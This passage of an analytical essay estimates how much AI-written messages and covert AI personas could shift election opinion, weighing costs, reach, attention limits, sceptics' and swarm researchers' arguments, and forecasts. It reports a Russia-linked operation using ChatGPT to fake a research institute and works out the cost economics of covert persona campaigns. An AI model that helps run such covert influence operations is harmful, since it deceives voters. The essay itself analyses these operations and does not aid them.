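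More persuasive models would narrow the gap but not close it. If the effect used in the cost calculation were 50% larger, the cost range would fall from $48–74 to $32–49. Reducing the effect to reflect real-life conditions would raise the cost again, though the reduction should probably be smaller than for ads, because a person who types a reply is paying attention.

Getting large numbers of people into conversations is also difficult. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would win 5,500 supporters. The researchers calculated that showing the $1 advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and win 57,000 supporters, or 44 for every 100,000 people who saw it.

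The calculation covers campaigns that openly pay for attention. A covert persona can comment for free, but its operator has to pay for realistic accounts and replace the ones that platforms remove.

### Why cheaper writing adds little by itself

In the unpaid Meta campaign, running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and finding someone to talk to cost $3.63. The cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73 if the model had been free, and to $37 if twice as many people had responded to the same advertisement.

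*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument for online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In the campaign ad tests described earlier, for example, choosing the best of 1,000 presidential ads would raise the effect from 0.8 points to about 1.8. By contrast, the X account that spread many of the Storm-1516 stories has over 630,000 followers. To match its audience, an operator would need 1,260 personas with 500 followers each and no followers in common.

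Extra posts also compete for the same reading time. Suppose a person reads 100 posts a day, chosen at random from everything available, and an operator writes one in every 1,000. The person then sees one of the operator's posts every ten days on average. If only the operator writes ten times as much, that rises to almost one a day, but if everyone does, it stays at one every ten days.

Real feeds are not random, and most posts by unknown accounts get less than a proportional share of attention. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* described a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute. The institute had papers, its own index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. It looked credible, but its posts reached few people.

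Automated writing is much more valuable once people start to reply. One person would need about 58 working weeks to hold 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, while a program can hold thousands in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. An operator using language models can therefore answer any number of people, but is still limited by how many want to talk.

Posts may still do as much as conversations, because more people see them. If a fifth of the public reads a message that would move survey participants by 3 points, 14 per cent of that effect survives in real life, and a third of what survives remains later, the average shift across the public is about 0.03 points. This is slightly more than in the worked case. However, the 14 per cent was an estimate for ads that people can't skip, and they can easily skip posts.

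### Is the past a good guide?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in October 2023. They argue that the internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads, and that a small group of people who want it do most of the reading, so adding more should make little difference. They also doubt that more realistic fakes or personalized messages would change much, since crude fakes already satisfy the people who look for them.

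In their article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues in effect reply that a study of people who scrolled past Russian tweets cannot show what effect personas would have if they replied to people, stayed active for months and seemed independent of each other.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different factors. The sceptics focus on reach and engagement, and the record supports them there, as with the tweets that nobody liked and the 1 per cent of people who answer a text. The swarm argument is mainly about how large the effect is and how long it lasts, and the older studies offer little evidence on either. The sceptics also wrote before the experiments on conversation appeared. Their argument about demand fits articles better than replies, because many people who post an opinion want somebody to answer, even though few go looking for propaganda.

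The national shift would still not be large if most of the claims about swarms were correct. Suppose apparent independence doubles the effect from 3 points to 6 and regular contact prevents any decay. If 2 per cent of the public takes part, the national average moves by 0.12 points. Moving it by a full point would require about 17 per cent to take part.

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments provide the strongest evidence of AI persuasion, take a middle position. They note that existing attitudes and limited attention have always restricted lasting changes of opinion, and that AI "does not obviously remove either constraint". They add that platforms may tighten their identity checks, which would reduce the personas' reach. But they also cite research in which texts from friends were unusually effective, which gives some support to the idea that a persona could become more persuasive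 as people get to know it.

In October 2026, DiResta concluded that AI can improve what foreign campaigns produce but that their influence on opinion remains in question. That is a fair reading of the evidence, although the response rates justify somewhat more confidence that a national effect would be small.

A shift of 0.02 points is far too small for the studies of 2016 to detect, so they cannot settle the question. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 24.5 million people in each group. Past campaigns are therefore a reasonable guide to how many people a campaign reaches, but a poor one to the effect of an hour-long conversation with a persona.

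### Forecasts so far

Before the 2024 American election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and false evidence of fraud. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms*, published in October 2026, says 2024 was "supposed to be" the first AI election and repeats the warning for the midterms. A month after the vote, there were documented fakes, and chatbots had repeated a false story, but there was no published evidence that AI campaigns had changed how people voted.

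The sceptics' 2023 forecast has held up so far, because nobody has documented a large effect on opinion. In May 2025, Chen and colleagues predicted that the risk would grow as models improved and as it became easier to get people to talk with them. Models have since improved a great deal, but the text campaigns of 2026 got about the same response as the 2025 advertisements.

People also seem to overestimate how much they will use the technology themselves. In May, 15 per cent of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). The 8 per cent in Pew's October survey is about half that, although Pew surveyed all adults and some people may have waited until the last few weeks.

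None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how many points opinion would move. A warning that AI "could" threaten an election and a prediction that its effects will be modest are both compatible with any result.

### What would change each side's mind

The sceptics should change their minds if a platform's records showed that personas had drawn a large part of a national public into repeated conversations. About 17 per cent would be enough if the effects also lasted. At a local level, a single well-documented case in which a few dozen personas changed the result of a ballot measure would be enough, because it would show that limited attention does not protect small communities.

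The swarm authors should change their view if a skilled network ran undetected for a year and only about 1 per cent of the people it approached ever talked with it. It would also count against their view if a tenth conversation with the same persona had no more lasting effect than the first.

Researchers could test part of this now with a campaign that texts voters openly. As in the canvassing experiments, they should wait until a voter replies, then choose at random whether the program talks about the candidate or about something unrelated. So few people reply that comparing everyone who got a text with everyone who didn't would not work. A campaign the size of Wisconsin's would give them about 5,000 people in each group. If a third of these people answered a survey a month later, the study could detect a lasting effect of about 2.4 points among people who had not been paid to talk.
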